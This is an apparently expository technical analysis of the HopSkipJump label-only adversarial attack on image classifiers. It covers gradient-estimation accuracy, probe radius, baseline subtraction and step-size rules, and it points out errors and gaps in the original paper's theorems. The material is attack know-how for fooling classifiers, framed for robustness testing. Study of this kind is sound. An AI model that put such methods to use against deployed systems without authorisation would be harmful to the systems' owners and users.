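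Measurements on real networks are scarcer. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li et al., 2021) compared the estimated and true gradients while HopSkipJump and six related attacks ran against a ResNet-18 network. On ImageNet, the plotted cosine between the two gradients was no higher than about 0.03 for any attack. This is consistent with the calculated 0.02, although a plot on that scale cannot confirm the formula precisely. Attacks with higher cosines also reached smaller perturbations sooner, so the cosine is a useful guide to an attack's performance.

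Their CIFAR-10 results cannot be used to check the figure of 0.14, because the researchers enlarged the images to 224×224 before the attack. This increased the number of values the attack had to search from 3,072 to 150,528.

The number of dimensions searched is the most important term in the formula, and several later attacks reduce it. *QEBA* draws its probes from a smaller set of directions, such as smooth patterns made by enlarging a low-resolution image. If this set spans $n$ dimensions and captures a fraction $\rho$ of the gradient's length, the expected cosine is $c_n\rho\sqrt{B/n}$. A randomly chosen set doesn't help, because it captures only about $\sqrt{n/d}$ of the gradient's length, which cancels the gain from searching fewer dimensions.

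Smooth patterns capture more of the gradient because its values tend to be similar at neighbouring pixels. In the *QEBA* experiments, a set with one-sixteenth of the dimensions contained half the gradient's length. Li and colleagues report that this raises the expected cosine from 0.02 to around 0.06, but their formula gives about 0.04.

### How much a label loses compared with a score

HopSkipJump's estimator resembles those of zeroth-order optimisation, which minimises a function by using its values but not its gradient. Score-based attacks work this way. A common estimator for a function $f$ is

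$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i,$$

where $\sigma$ is a small step, $q$ is the number of random directions and $f(x)$ takes one extra query. Each direction has a weight equal to the measured slope of $f$ along it. HopSkipJump replaces this weight with +1 or −1.

The replacement works only at the boundary, where $S(x)=0$ and $S(x+\delta u)$ therefore has the same sign as the difference $S(x+\delta u)-S(x)$. One label is then enough to determine whether $S$ rises or falls in the direction of the probe.

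*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) approximates the expected cosine as $\sqrt{q/(d+q-1)}$ for the estimator that uses function values. With 100 directions, this is 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.026 on ImageNet, compared with 0.14 and 0.021 from labels. By the two formulas, the label-based estimator needs about $\pi/2$, or 1.57, times as many probes to reach the same cosine.

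This is a surprisingly small loss from replacing a precise number with a single bit. The sign carries most of the useful information because the slopes along random directions are mostly of similar size. Exact values help mainly by giving little weight to probes that run almost parallel to the boundary, whereas labels give every probe the same weight.

Scores have other advantages that the comparison leaves out. They work at any point, so a score-based attack does not need to find the boundary first. Unlike labels, scores also show how steep the function is, and with enough queries they give almost the exact gradient.

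The Limited Attack of Ilyas and colleagues uses 2,500 labels to approximate scores at 50 points, which is much less accurate than using each label as a separate probe. On a 299×299 colour image, exact scores along 50 random directions would give a cosine of about 0.014, and approximate scores should give a lower one. Using the 2,500 labels as separate probes from a point on a flat boundary would give a cosine of about 0.077.

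### What rejected proposals are worth

Chen and colleagues say the Boundary Attack is inefficient partly because it discards its failed moves. The batch formula also gives a rough idea of how much the attack loses by doing this.

On a flat boundary, about half of all random probes land on the non-adversarial side. If HopSkipJump discarded these, a batch of 100 would have only about 50 useful probes, and the cosine between the estimated and true normals on CIFAR-10 would drop from 0.14 to 0.10. The attacker would need twice as many queries to get back to 0.14.

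The Boundary Attack also acts on each success separately. On CIFAR-10, a successful random move has an average cosine of only 0.014 with the normal, a tenth of what HopSkipJump gets from 100 probes. The Boundary Attack therefore moves before it has enough labels to estimate the normal direction. HopSkipJump collects the whole batch of labels before moving, so it takes one better-aligned step and searches for the boundary again only once per batch.

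## Choosing the probe radius and subtracting the average label

The calculations so far assume that $x$ lies exactly on the decision boundary. But the binary search leaves it slightly inside the adversarial region, so more than half of the probes around it tend to get the label +1. If the probes are too short, they all get +1, and the batch gives no information about the normal direction.

HopSkipJump ties the probe radius $\delta$ to the search threshold $\theta$ so that the probes are long enough to cross the boundary. It also subtracts the batch's average label from each label, which removes the extra noise that an uneven batch causes.

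### How a small offset unbalances the labels

Let $h$ be the distance from $x$ to the boundary, and assume for now that the boundary is flat. A probe in direction $u$ moves $\delta u_1$ along the normal, where $u_1$ is the component of $u$ in that direction. The probe crosses the boundary and gets the label −1 only if

$$u_1 < -\frac{h}{\delta}.$$

The share of random probes that cross the boundary depends heavily on the dimension. Suppose $x$ is inside the adversarial region, a tenth of a probe radius from the boundary. In two dimensions, 47% of probes cross it, but for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, only about one in 70 million does.

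The reason is that random directions in high dimensions cluster near the sphere's equator, an effect called concentration of measure. On CIFAR-10, a probe typically moves toward or away from the boundary by just 2% of its length, so it almost never crosses a boundary that is 10% of its length away.

Since $u_1$ is nearly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, it helps to measure the offset in standard deviations of the probes' movement along the normal:

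$$k = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,h}{\delta}.$$

The expected share of +1 labels is then $\Phi(k)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The labels split evenly at $k=0$, while about one probe in 740 gets a −1 at $k=3$.

An offset does not bias the estimate's direction on a flat boundary. The mirror-image argument still applies, so the sideways parts cancel in expectation, leaving only the part along the normal. But the offset shrinks that part by a factor of $e^{-k^2/2}$, while the sideways noise stays the same size.

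A larger $\delta$ reduces $k$, but the probes then reach parts of the boundary that have curved away, which can bias the estimate. Choosing $\delta$ therefore differs from choosing the step in ordinary numerical differentiation, where the best step is close to the limit set by rounding errors. $\delta$ must also be large compared with the error of the binary search.

### Deriving the radius

Let $D=\|\tilde{x}-x^\star\|_2$ be the distance from the original input to the point where the binary search starts. The search leaves a gap of at most $\theta D$ along its line, so $h \le \theta D$.

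Chen and colleagues work with the hidden score $S$ instead of $h$. They bound the probability of a −1 label by

$$\mathbb{P}(\varphi=-1) \le \frac{2}{c}\,e^{-c^2/2}, \qquad c=\frac{\sqrt{d-2}\;S(x)}{\delta\,\|\nabla S(x)\|_2}.$$

Close to the boundary, $S(x)$ is about $h$ times the length of the gradient, so $c$ is almost the same as $k$. The bound falls very quickly once $c$ is larger than 1. To prevent this, the attack sets

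$$\delta = \sqrt{d}\,\theta D.$$

Substituting this radius and the largest possible offset into the definition of $k$ gives

$$k \le \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\theta D}{\sqrt{d}\,\theta D} = 1.$$

The offset is therefore at most one standard deviation of the probes' movement along the normal. On a flat boundary, about 84% of the probes share a label in the worst case, since $\Phi(1)=0.84$, and the other 16% land on the far side of the boundary. The paper's bound cannot show this, because at $c=1$ it only limits the probability to at most 1.2.

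This fixes the ratio of $\delta$ to $\theta$ but not their sizes. For those, Chen and colleagues use Theorem 2, whose limit on the curvature error stays the same for larger images only if $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. Setting $\sqrt{d}\,\theta D = D/d$ gives

$$\theta = d^{-3/2}, \qquad \delta = \frac{D}{d}.$$

The L-infinity attack uses a different power of $d$ for $\theta$.

At a distance $D$ of 16 from a CIFAR-10 original, the probe radius is only 0.005, and at a distance of 0.2 it is 0.00007. The radius shrinks with $D$ because the binary search stops when the remaining interval is a fixed fraction of the line's length, so a shorter line leaves a smaller offset from the boundary.

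The offset is usually smaller than the worst case. The search can only halve its interval, so the last interval is typically narrower than the threshold allows, at 65% of the allowed width on CIFAR-10 and 87% on ImageNet. This lowers the largest expected share of +1 labels to 74% and 81%, respectively. The offset can be smaller still because the crossing can be anywhere in that interval, and because the search line often meets the boundary at an angle, which makes $h$ shorter than the gap along the line.

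### What happens with a radius ten times smaller

If a tester divides $\delta$ by ten and leaves $\theta$ alone, the largest possible $k$ rises from 1 to 10, and the probability that a probe crosses the boundary falls below $10^{-23}$. No realistic number of queries would then produce a −1.

Most searches end closer to the boundary than that, but not close enough. If the search line is perpendicular to the boundary and the crossing is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width $\theta$, about 75% of batches with 100 probes contain only one label. Larger batches barely help, since the figure is still about 69% with 700 probes.

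The solution is to reduce $\theta$ by the same factor, which keeps $k$ at or below 1 and takes only three or four more queries per search.

### Subtracting the average label

Even at the recommended radius, a batch can have far more +1 labels than −1 labels. Chen and colleagues therefore compute the average label, called the baseline,

$$\bar{\varphi}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi(x+\delta u_b),$$

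and subtract it from each label in the estimate:

$$\hat{g}=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\varphi(x+\delta u_b)-\bar{\varphi}\big)\,u_b.$$

Subtracting the average label takes no extra queries. Dividing by $B-1$ instead of $B$ keeps the expected value the same as without the subtraction, because each probe's own label is part of the average. The choice of divisor doesn't affect the attack, because the attack rescales the result to length 1.

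Suppose 84 of 100 probes get +1 and 16 get −1. Subtracting the baseline of 0.68 turns each +1 into 0.32 and each −1 into −1.68. A probe with the rarer label then counts about five times as much as one with the common label, and the two groups have the same total weight. The corrected estimate therefore points from the average position of the non-adversarial probes to the average position of the adversarial ones.

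Without the correction, the 84 adversarial probes dominate the sum. Most of them got +1 only because $x$ was already inside the region, so their directions give little information about the normal.

### How much noise the baseline removes

The variance of a random vector is the sum of the variances of its components. Let $m$ be the expected label, which the baseline estimates. The effect on the variance then follows in three steps:

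1. In the plain estimate, each probe contributes $\varphi u$, a vector of length 1. The expected contribution is very short in high dimensions, so the variance per probe is close to 1.
2. In the corrected estimate, each probe contributes approximately $(\varphi-m)u$, whose squared length is $(\varphi-m)^2$.
3. The average of $(\varphi-m)^2$ is the variance of the label. Since $\varphi^2$ is always 1, this equals $1-m^2$.

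The ratio of the two variances is therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g})}{\mathrm{Var}(g)} \approx 1-m^2.$$

The baseline does not reduce the variance at $m=0$. It removes 25% of it at $m=0.5$, about 47% at $m=0.68$ (the worst case for the recommended radius) and 64% at $m=0.8$.

A lower variance doesn't fully make up for the weaker signal. A formula for the expected cosine from Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, an adaptation of the attack for models with random outputs, helps to measure what remains. For a plain estimate from $B$ probes at a model without noise, it gives

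$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{d-1}{B\alpha^2}}}, \qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-k^2/2}.$$

(The published equation for $\alpha$ multiplies the offset by the probes' spread where it should divide by it.) At $k=0$ this is essentially the batch formula from the previous section. With an offset, the plain estimate needs $e^{k^2}$ times as many probes to reach the same cosine, and the corrected estimate needs about $e^{k^2}(1-m^2)$ times as many:

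| Offset $k$ | Share of +1 labels | Average label $m$ | Probes needed, plain | Probes needed, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.38 | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| 1 | 84% | 0.68 | 2.7× | 1.5× |
| 2 | 98% | 0.95 | 55× | 4.9× |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.997 | 8,100× | 44× |

At the largest offset the recommended radius allows, the attack needs 2.7 times as many probes without the baseline and 1.5 times as many with it. The baseline helps more at larger offsets, but only if the batch contains both labels. At $k=3$, a batch of 100 has an 87% chance of containing no −1.

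The table also suggests that the recommended $\theta$ is slightly too loose. One more query per search halves the largest offset, from $k=1$ to $k=0.5$. In the worst case, the corrected estimate then needs about 110 probes instead of 145 to match 100 probes taken exactly on the boundary. On average, the extra query saves about ten probes. PopSkipJump uses this trade-off to stop searching once another search query would save less than one probe.

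### Theorem 3

Chen and colleagues give a formal version of the variance result. Their Theorem 3 states that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}) < \mathrm{Var}(g)\,(1-\psi),$$

$$\psi=\frac{2}{\sigma^2(B-1)}\big(2Bm^2-1\big)-\frac{2B-1}{(B-1)^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single probe's contribution, which is close to 1.

This formula contains an error. For large batches it gives $\psi\approx 4m^2$, so the variance would have to be negative whenever $m$ is above 0.5. The proof has $(\mathbb{E}[\varphi]-\tfrac12)^2$ where the theorem has $m^2$, which makes sense only if the labels are 0 and 1. The average of such labels is $(1+m)/2$, so the squared term equals $m^2/4$. With the paper's usual labels of −1 and +1, the formula should be

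$$\psi=\frac{2}{\sigma^2(B-1)}\left(\frac{Bm^2}{2}-1\right)-\frac{2B-1}{(B-1)^2}.$$

For large batches this gives $\psi\approx m^2$, which matches the direct calculation. With 100 probes and $m=0.68$, it guarantees a reduction of about 43%.

The paper summarises the condition for a reduction as $|m|=\Omega(B^{-1/2})$, so the magnitude of the average label must be at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{B}$. The corrected formula guarantees a reduction once $|m|$ exceeds about $2/\sqrt{B}$, which is 0.2 for 100 probes and 0.08 for 700.

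The theorem is somewhat conservative. Keeping the factor of $B-1$ in the direct calculation gives a variance ratio of approximately $(1-m^2)\,B/(B-1)$, so subtracting the baseline leaves the variance unchanged at $|m|=1/\sqrt{B}$. For smaller $|m|$, subtracting it increases the variance by at most 1% in a batch of 100. The attack can therefore subtract the baseline every time, without checking whether the labels are uneven.

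### When every label is the same

If all the labels in a batch agree, each one equals the baseline, so every term in the corrected estimate is zero and the attack cannot rescale the result to length 1.

If every probe is adversarial, Holistic AI's code uses the average of the probe directions, and if none is, it uses the reverse of that average. This is the same as the plain estimate. It prevents a division by zero, but the direction is hardly better than a single random one.

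The attack can continue from there, because the next stage halves the step until the new point is adversarial. The output remains a valid adversarial example, but the attack has used 100 or more queries to choose a random direction. If this happens often, the attack makes little progress, and the model looks more robust than it is.

A tester can detect the problem by recording the average label of each batch. Values at or near +1 in batch after batch suggest that $\delta$ is too small for the chosen $\theta$. If the average is clearly negative, the boundary probably bends around $x$, leaving $x$ in a narrow part of the adversarial region, or the model gives inconsistent labels. An offset alone can't explain a negative average, because the search returns an adversarial point and the offset can therefore only push the average up. Subtracting the average label reduces the noise from an uneven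 batch whether most of its labels are positive or negative.

Holistic AI's code also clips each probe to the allowed range of input values, then uses the clipped displacement in the average. Clipping can make the displacements lopsided, since a value already at the minimum can only increase. In a batch with uneven labels, this would bias the plain estimate. Subtracting the average label removes that bias too, because displacements unrelated to the label then cancel in expectation.

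### Testing the radius and the baseline

Chen and colleagues tested both choices on a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They ran the L2 attack on randomly chosen images and examined the direction estimates at iterations 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. At each iteration they tried five radii, from 0.01 to 100 times the proposed radius, with and without subtracting the average label. Because they had full access to the network, they could measure the cosine between each estimate and the true gradient.

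The proposed radius gave the highest cosine on average. Subtracting the average label improved the estimates further, particularly at poorly chosen radii, where the labels were very uneven. Both results fit the theory, although they come from one network and one dataset.

However, the experiment may not have tested the radius used in the algorithm. The appendix defines the proposed radius as $10\sqrt{d}\,\theta D$, ten times the value in the main text, without explanation. The extra factor of 10 could be a misprint. If it is correct, the radius from the main text was the one labelled 0.1, and it did worse than a radius ten times larger. That would be plausible, since the larger radius limits $k$ to 0.1 and nearly eliminates the loss from the offset.

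PopSkipJump's experiments suggest that the ratio between $\delta$ and $\theta$ matters more than the radius itself. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on ordinary networks without noise and increased the radius from $D/d$ to $D$, adjusting $\theta$ to keep the ratio the same. The final perturbations hardly changed in size. This is surprising at the upper end, where the probes are as long as the distance to the original and curvature should matter. In Chen and colleagues' test, radii 10 and 100 times the proposed one gave lower cosines. The two studies measured different things, though, and an attack may tolerate less accurate directions without ending much farther from the original.

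*Boundary Attack++* (Chen and Jordan, 2019), the earlier version of the attack, set $\theta=0.01/\sqrt{d}$ and $\delta=0.01D$. The ratio of $\delta$ to $\theta$ is the same as in HopSkipJump, but the probe radius is 31 times larger on CIFAR-10 and about 1,500 times larger on ImageNet. The looser threshold also shortens each search from 18 queries to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 26 to 16 on ImageNet. Some toolkits still use these values.

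Numerical precision is another reason to prefer longer probes on large images. Chen and colleagues reached a median distance of 0.84 from the ImageNet originals after 20,000 untargeted queries. At that distance, a radius of $D/d$ changes each input value by only about $1.4\times10^{-8}$. Most networks compute with 32-bit numbers, and neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so rounding can distort the probes or determine their labels. With a radius of $0.01D$, the typical change is over 300 times that gap, though still far too small to survive rounding to an 8-bit image.

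## Choosing the step size, and what the convergence theorem guarantees

The batch of probes gives the attack a direction $v_t$ of length 1 at the boundary point $x_t$, where $t$ counts the iterations. A separate rule sets the step size. Chen and colleagues begin each iteration with

$$\xi_t = \frac{\|x_t-x^\star\|_2}{\sqrt{t}}.$$

The first step is therefore as long as the distance to the original, the fourth is half that distance and the 25th a fifth. The attack then proceeds as follows:

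1. Query the point $x_t+\xi_t v_t$.
2. If the label is −1, halve $\xi_t$ and query again.
3. Once the label is +1, keep that point as $\tilde{x}_t$ and run the binary search between it and $x^\star$.

The halving eventually ends because the previous binary search left $x_t$ slightly inside the adversarial region, so a short enough step in any direction stays inside. The paper's Algorithm 2 has $\varepsilon_t$ in the halving test where it should have $\xi_t$.

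If the boundary is flat, a step in a direction that points into the adversarial region never needs halving, since it is adversarial at any length. Halving matters where the boundary curves so that a long step leaves the region. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 10 and $x_t$ is on its surface. A step whose direction has cosine $c$ with the inward normal stays inside the ball only if it is shorter than $20c$. At $c=0.14$ the limit is 2.8, so a step that starts at 10 fails at 10 and 5 and succeeds at 2.5. At $c=0.02$ the limit is 0.4, and the attack needs six queries to get down to 0.31. A poorly aligned direction hurts the attack mainly by shortening its step, since six queries are few compared with a batch of 100 probes.

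### Four iterations on a flat boundary

Let the boundary be a flat wall at distance $h$ from $x^\star$, and let $x_t$ be a point on it at distance $D$. The estimated direction has cosine $c$ with the normal, so a step of length $\xi$ takes the attack $\xi c$ beyond the wall. The rest of the step runs parallel to the wall in a random direction. In thousands of dimensions, that part is almost perpendicular to the line from $x^\star$ to $x_t$, so the squared distance from $x^\star$ after the step is close to

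$$D^2+\xi^2+2h\xi c.$$

The search then moves straight back toward $x^\star$. The outer point is $h+\xi c$ from $x^\star$ in the direction of the normal, and the wall is only $h$ away, so the search shrinks the whole displacement by the factor $h/(h+\xi c)$. The new squared distance is

$$D_{\text{new}}^2=\big(D^2+\xi^2+2h\xi c\big)\left(\frac{h}{h+\xi c}\right)^2.$$

With $h=1$ and $D=10$, the first step has length 10. On a CIFAR-10 image, 100 probes give a direction whose cosine with the normal is about 0.14, which is 82° off. The step moves the attack from 10 to 14.2 units away from $x^\star$, but also from 1 to 2.4 units along the normal. The line back to $x^\star$ therefore crosses the wall 1/2.4 of the way out, at a distance of 5.9, so even this very inaccurate step removes about 40% of the perturbation.

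The next three iterations use shorter steps and larger batches, with cosines from the batch-accuracy formula:

| Iteration | Distance before | Step size | Cosine | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.14 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 0.17 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 0.19 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.20 | 2.9 |

These four iterations take roughly 700 queries. With the exact normal, the first step alone would bring the distance down to 1.35.

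For the same first step on a 224×224 image, the cosine is about 0.02, so the step adds only 0.2 units along the normal. The search ends at a distance of 11.8 from $x^\star$, farther than before. The attack accepts this result because it checks only whether the new point is adversarial, not whether it is closer. A tester should therefore keep the closest adversarial example found during the run, which may not be the last one.

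### Why the step has to shrink

The flat-boundary formula also shows which step would have been best. Let $r=h/D$, which is 0.1 at the start of the example and 1 at the nearest point of the wall. Setting the derivative of the new distance to zero gives

$$\xi_{\text{best}} = D\cdot\frac{c\,(1-r^2)}{r\,(1-c^2)}.$$

For the first CIFAR-10 step this is 14.1, which would give a distance of 5.85 instead of 5.93, so starting at $\xi=D$ is almost as good. For the ImageNet step it is only 2.0, and even that would reduce the distance by just 2%.

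As the attack nears the closest point, $r$ approaches 1 and the best step shrinks to zero, even as a fraction of the distance. When $c$ is much smaller than $r$, any step longer than about twice the best one increases the distance, because the sideways noise adds more distance than the progress along the normal removes.

By the 50th iteration, the step is 14% of the distance and the cosine on CIFAR-10 is about 0.36. At these values, a step helps until the distance falls to 1.09 times the smallest possible. If the step were as long as the full distance, it would stop helping at about 1.6 times. On ImageNet, where the cosine is about 0.05 at that stage, even the shortened step stops helping at about 1.9 times. The attack can go further only because later iterations use even shorter steps and larger batches.

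### Testing other step rules

Chen and colleagues compared seven step-size rules, all combined with halving, in the same CIFAR-10 setup as their test of the probe radius. Three scale with the distance $D$: $D/\sqrt{t}$, $D/t$ and $D$ with no decay. The fourth is a grid search that tries step sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, runs a binary search from each and keeps whichever ends closest to the original. The last three are constant steps of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0.

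The square-root rule had the smallest median distance. The grid search, which looks directly for the best length, used more queries early on but eventually converged at a comparable rate. Linear decay and no decay were slightly slower, and the constant steps did clearly worse.

Constant steps did poorly because the distance shrinks so much during the attack. On the same type of network, the median distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.13 after 20,000. A step of 0.01 is less than 2% of the first distance, while a step of 1.0 is nearly eight times the second. Halving does not reliably correct a step that is too long, because the step can be adversarial and still end farther away. Scaling the step with the distance therefore seems to matter more than the exact rate of decay. However, the experiment covered only one network for small images, and the best decay could be different on larger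 images, where cosines are much lower.

### What Theorem 1 states

Chen and colleagues chose the square-root rule because of a convergence theorem, which they proved for an idealised version of the attack. This version uses the true gradient of $S$ in place of the probes, and lands exactly on the boundary after every step. The theorem makes four further assumptions:

- The classifier has two classes.
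- $S$ is twice differentiable, and between any two points no farther from $x^\star$ than the starting point, its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them.
- The length of the gradient stays above some positive number everywhere on the boundary.
- The step size is $\xi_t=\|x_t-x^\star\|_2\,t^{-q}$, with $q$ strictly between 1/2 and 1.

The theorem measures progress by the cosine of the angle between the line from $x^\star$ to $x_t$ and the gradient at $x_t$:

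$$r_t=\frac{\langle x_t-x^\star,\,\nabla S(x_t)\rangle}{\|x_t-x^\star\|_2\,\|\nabla S(x_t)\|_2}.$$

On a flat boundary this is the ratio $h/D$ used above, and it rises from 0.10 to 0.34 over the four iterations in the table. At $r_t=1$ the line from $x^\star$ meets the boundary at a right angle. Sliding a tiny distance along the boundary then leaves the distance to $x^\star$ unchanged to first order, which makes $x_t$ a stationary point. Theorem 1 states that, for some constant $K$,

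$$0\le 1-r_t\le K\,t^{\,q-1}.$$

The bound shrinks fastest when $q$ is close to 1/2, but even then it shrinks slowly. Reducing it to a tenth takes about 316 times as many iterations at $q=0.6$, and ten billion times as many at $q=0.9$. In the proof, the constant in the bound depends on $L$, the smallest gradient on the boundary and the distance to the original, so it varies with the model and the image, although the paper calls it universal. An attacker who sees only labels cannot calculate this constant, and so cannot use the theorem to work out how many iterations a particular run needs.

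### How the proof works

The proof tracks how much each iteration changes the squared distance to $x^\star$. Write $\eta_t=t^{-q}$ for the step as a fraction of the distance.

1. The step multiplies the squared distance by $1+2\eta_t r_t+\eta_t^2$. The search back multiplies it by $s_t^2$, where $s_t$ is the fraction of the outer point's distance that remains.
2. Both $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ are on the boundary, so $S$ is zero at each. A second-order Taylor expansion between them limits how far the boundary can bend, which gives

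$$s_t\le\frac{r_t+\eta_t\kappa_t}{r_t+\eta_t(1+\kappa_t)},\qquad \kappa_t=\frac{3L\,\|x_t-x^\star\|_2}{2\,\|\nabla S(x_t)\|_2}.$$

   The number $\kappa_t$ measures curvature. At $\kappa_t=0$ the right-hand side is $h/(h+\xi)$, the flat-boundary factor for an exact normal.
3. If $r_t<\eta_t$, the line from $x^\star$ meets the boundary at a very shallow angle. Once $t$ is large, each such iteration shrinks the distance by at least a fixed percentage.
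4. Let $p_t=(1-r_t^2)/r_t$, which falls to zero as $r_t$ approaches 1. If $r_t\ge\eta_t$, the squared distance changes by a factor of at most

$$1-a\,\eta_t\,p_t+b\,\eta_t^2,$$

   where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The middle term is the progress. The last term is the cost of taking a step of finite length.
5. The original input is not on the boundary, so the distance can never fall to zero. The shallow-angle case can therefore occur only finitely often, and the total progress must be finite. Because $q>1/2$, the costs $\eta_t^2=t^{-2q}$ also have a finite sum, which leaves

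$$\sum_{t} t^{-q}\,\frac{1-r_t^2}{r_t}<\infty.$$

6. The proof concludes that each term of this sum is $o(1/t)$, meaning that $t$ times the term tends to zero. Multiplying by $t^q$ gives the rate in the theorem.

### A gap in the last step

The conclusion in step 6 does not follow from a finite sum. For example, a series whose term is $1/k^2$ at each position $t=2^k$ and zero everywhere else has a finite sum, yet its term is about ten times $1/t$ at position 1,024 and more than 2,600 times $1/t$ at position 1,048,576.

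The missing condition is that the terms decrease. If a decreasing sequence of positive numbers has a finite sum, its terms are $o(1/n)$. Combettes and Madariaga (2026) trace this result to Olivier in 1827 in *Almost Supermartingale Extensions of Olivier's Theorem*, and they also quote a weighted version that fits this proof exactly. The weights $t^{-q}$ add up to about $t^{1-q}/(1-q)$ over the first $t$ iterations, so if $(1-r_t^2)/r_t$ decreased at every iteration, it would be $o(t^{q-1})$, the rate that Chen and colleagues state. Another version allows occasional increases if they are small enough.

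The proof limits how the distance to $x^\star$ changes, but it does not show that $r_t$ improves steadily. On a flat boundary $r_t$ does improve as the attack gets closer, because $r_t=h/D$ rises whenever the distance falls. On a wavy boundary, the attack can move closer to $x^\star$ and still arrive at a point where the line meets the boundary at a worse angle, which lowers $r_t$.

Much of the theorem still holds without the missing condition. Let $M$ be the finite sum. The smallest value of $(1-r_t^2)/r_t$ in the first $T$ iterations is at most $M$ divided by the total weight, and therefore at most on the order of $T^{q-1}$. So the best angle reached so far improves at the stated rate, even if the current angle does not.

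The rate also holds at almost every iteration. *Some open problems concerning the convergence of positive series* (2012) gives a version of Olivier's theorem for series whose terms need not decrease, in which $n$ times the $n$-th term tends to zero "in density". For the attack, this means that the share of iterations that miss the rate by any fixed margin tends to zero as the number of iterations grows.

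Convergence of $r_t$ to 1 can also be recovered, provided that each search ends at the crossing near $x_t$. Near $r_t=1$, one iteration can change $r_t by at most a fixed multiple of $t^{-q}$. The weights $t^{-q}$ over a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 must therefore total at least a fixed amount, so each such fall adds at least a fixed amount to the sum. Because the sum is finite, only finitely many such falls can occur. The gap therefore affects the rate at individual iterations but not the main conclusion.

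### Where the attack departs from the theorem

HopSkipJump's own step rule has $q=1/2$, which the theorem excludes. At that value the terms $\eta_t^2$ become $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ grows without limit, so step 5 fails. This hardly matters in practice, because an exponent of 0.51 would satisfy the theorem and make the 50th step only 4% shorter. For images, whose bounded pixel values also keep the distance bounded, the argument at $q=1/2$ still shows that the best value of $1-r_t$ in $T$ iterations is at most on the order of $\ln T/\sqrt{T}$. The linear rule in the step-size experiment has $q=1$, which the theorem also excludes, so the experiment tested only the two endpoints of the theorem's range and no value inside it.

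The use of the true gradient is a much larger departure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the convergence analysis assumes access to it. The flat-boundary formula shows what changes when the attack has only an estimate. For a small step, the squared distance changes by a factor of about

$$1-2\eta c\left(\frac1r-r\right)+\eta^2.$$

A lower cosine $c$ between the estimate and the exact normal reduces the attack's progress per step but leaves its sideways movement about the same. With a cosine of 0.14, the attack makes about a seventh of the progress per step that it would make with the exact normal. This suggests that the attack still converges, but more slowly, if the steps shrink and the estimates keep improving. Theorem 1 doesn't prove this, and Theorem 2 limits the bias of the average estimate, not the error of an estimate from a single batch. No theorem in the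 paper covers the complete label-only attack.

Real classifiers also break the smoothness assumptions. The ResNet and DenseNet models in Chen and colleagues' experiments contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the networks' gradients can jump where a unit switches on. With more than two classes, the boundary can also have corners where two wrong classes tie. The attack still succeeded on these networks and on a random forest, which has no gradient, but the theorem does not cover those experimental results.

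The theorem also assumes that input values can vary without limit, whereas the attack clips its points to the allowed range. If the nearest adversarial image has some pixels at 0 or 1, the line from $x^\star$ to it may not meet the boundary at a right angle, so $r$ can be well below 1 even for the best possible answer.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only convergence to a stationary point. Suppose the non-adversarial region around $x^\star$ is an ellipse, with the boundary 1 unit away along the short axis and 5 units away along the long axis. Then $r$ is 1 at all four ends of the axes, including the two 5 units away. An attack that used the true gradient and started exactly at a far end would never leave it. Random errors in the estimated direction would soon push the real attack away from that point, because moving sideways along the ellipse brings it closer to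 $x^\star$. These errors help much less at a true local minimum. Vo and colleagues' hard cases, where HopSkipJump stalled at a much larger distance than another attack reached, are consistent with this.

Anyone claiming that a model is robust therefore cannot cite Theorem 1 as evidence that the attack found the smallest perturbation. The distance from a HopSkipJump run is an upper bound on the smallest one, because the attack found an adversarial example at that distance, but a closer example may exist.

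### The "logarithmic dependence on dimension"

Chen and colleagues write that their choice of search threshold makes the number of queries depend logarithmically on dimension. This describes only the binary search, so it does not imply that the full attack needs almost as few queries for large images as for small ones.

The number of probes needed for a given cosine grows in proportion to $d$. HopSkipJump starts with 100 probes whatever the image size, so an iteration uses nearly as many queries on a small image as on a large one. The larger image instead slows progress, or causes the increase from 10 to 11.8 in the flat-boundary example.

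The paper's experiments fit this reading. Chen and colleagues report that the attack had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries, and they conjecture that the number of queries needed depends on the input dimension and the smoothness of the decision boundary.

### Guarantees for later attacks

Researchers have since published theorems for several other hard-label attacks. They bound different quantities, so their rates cannot be ranked against Theorem 1.

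Ma and colleagues write that boundary-following attacks, including HopSkipJump, lack convergence guarantees. This overlooks Theorem 1, though it is fair for the label-only attack. Their methods add directions from substitute models to the random ones used by Sign-OPT, and their theorems give the expected cosine between a single gradient estimate and the true gradient. With 100 directions, by their formula for Prior-OPT, the more accurate of the two methods, a substitute gradient whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.3 raises the estimate's typical cosine on a CIFAR-10 image from 0.14 to about 0.33. These results help predict progress per iteration, but they do not establish where the attack ends up.

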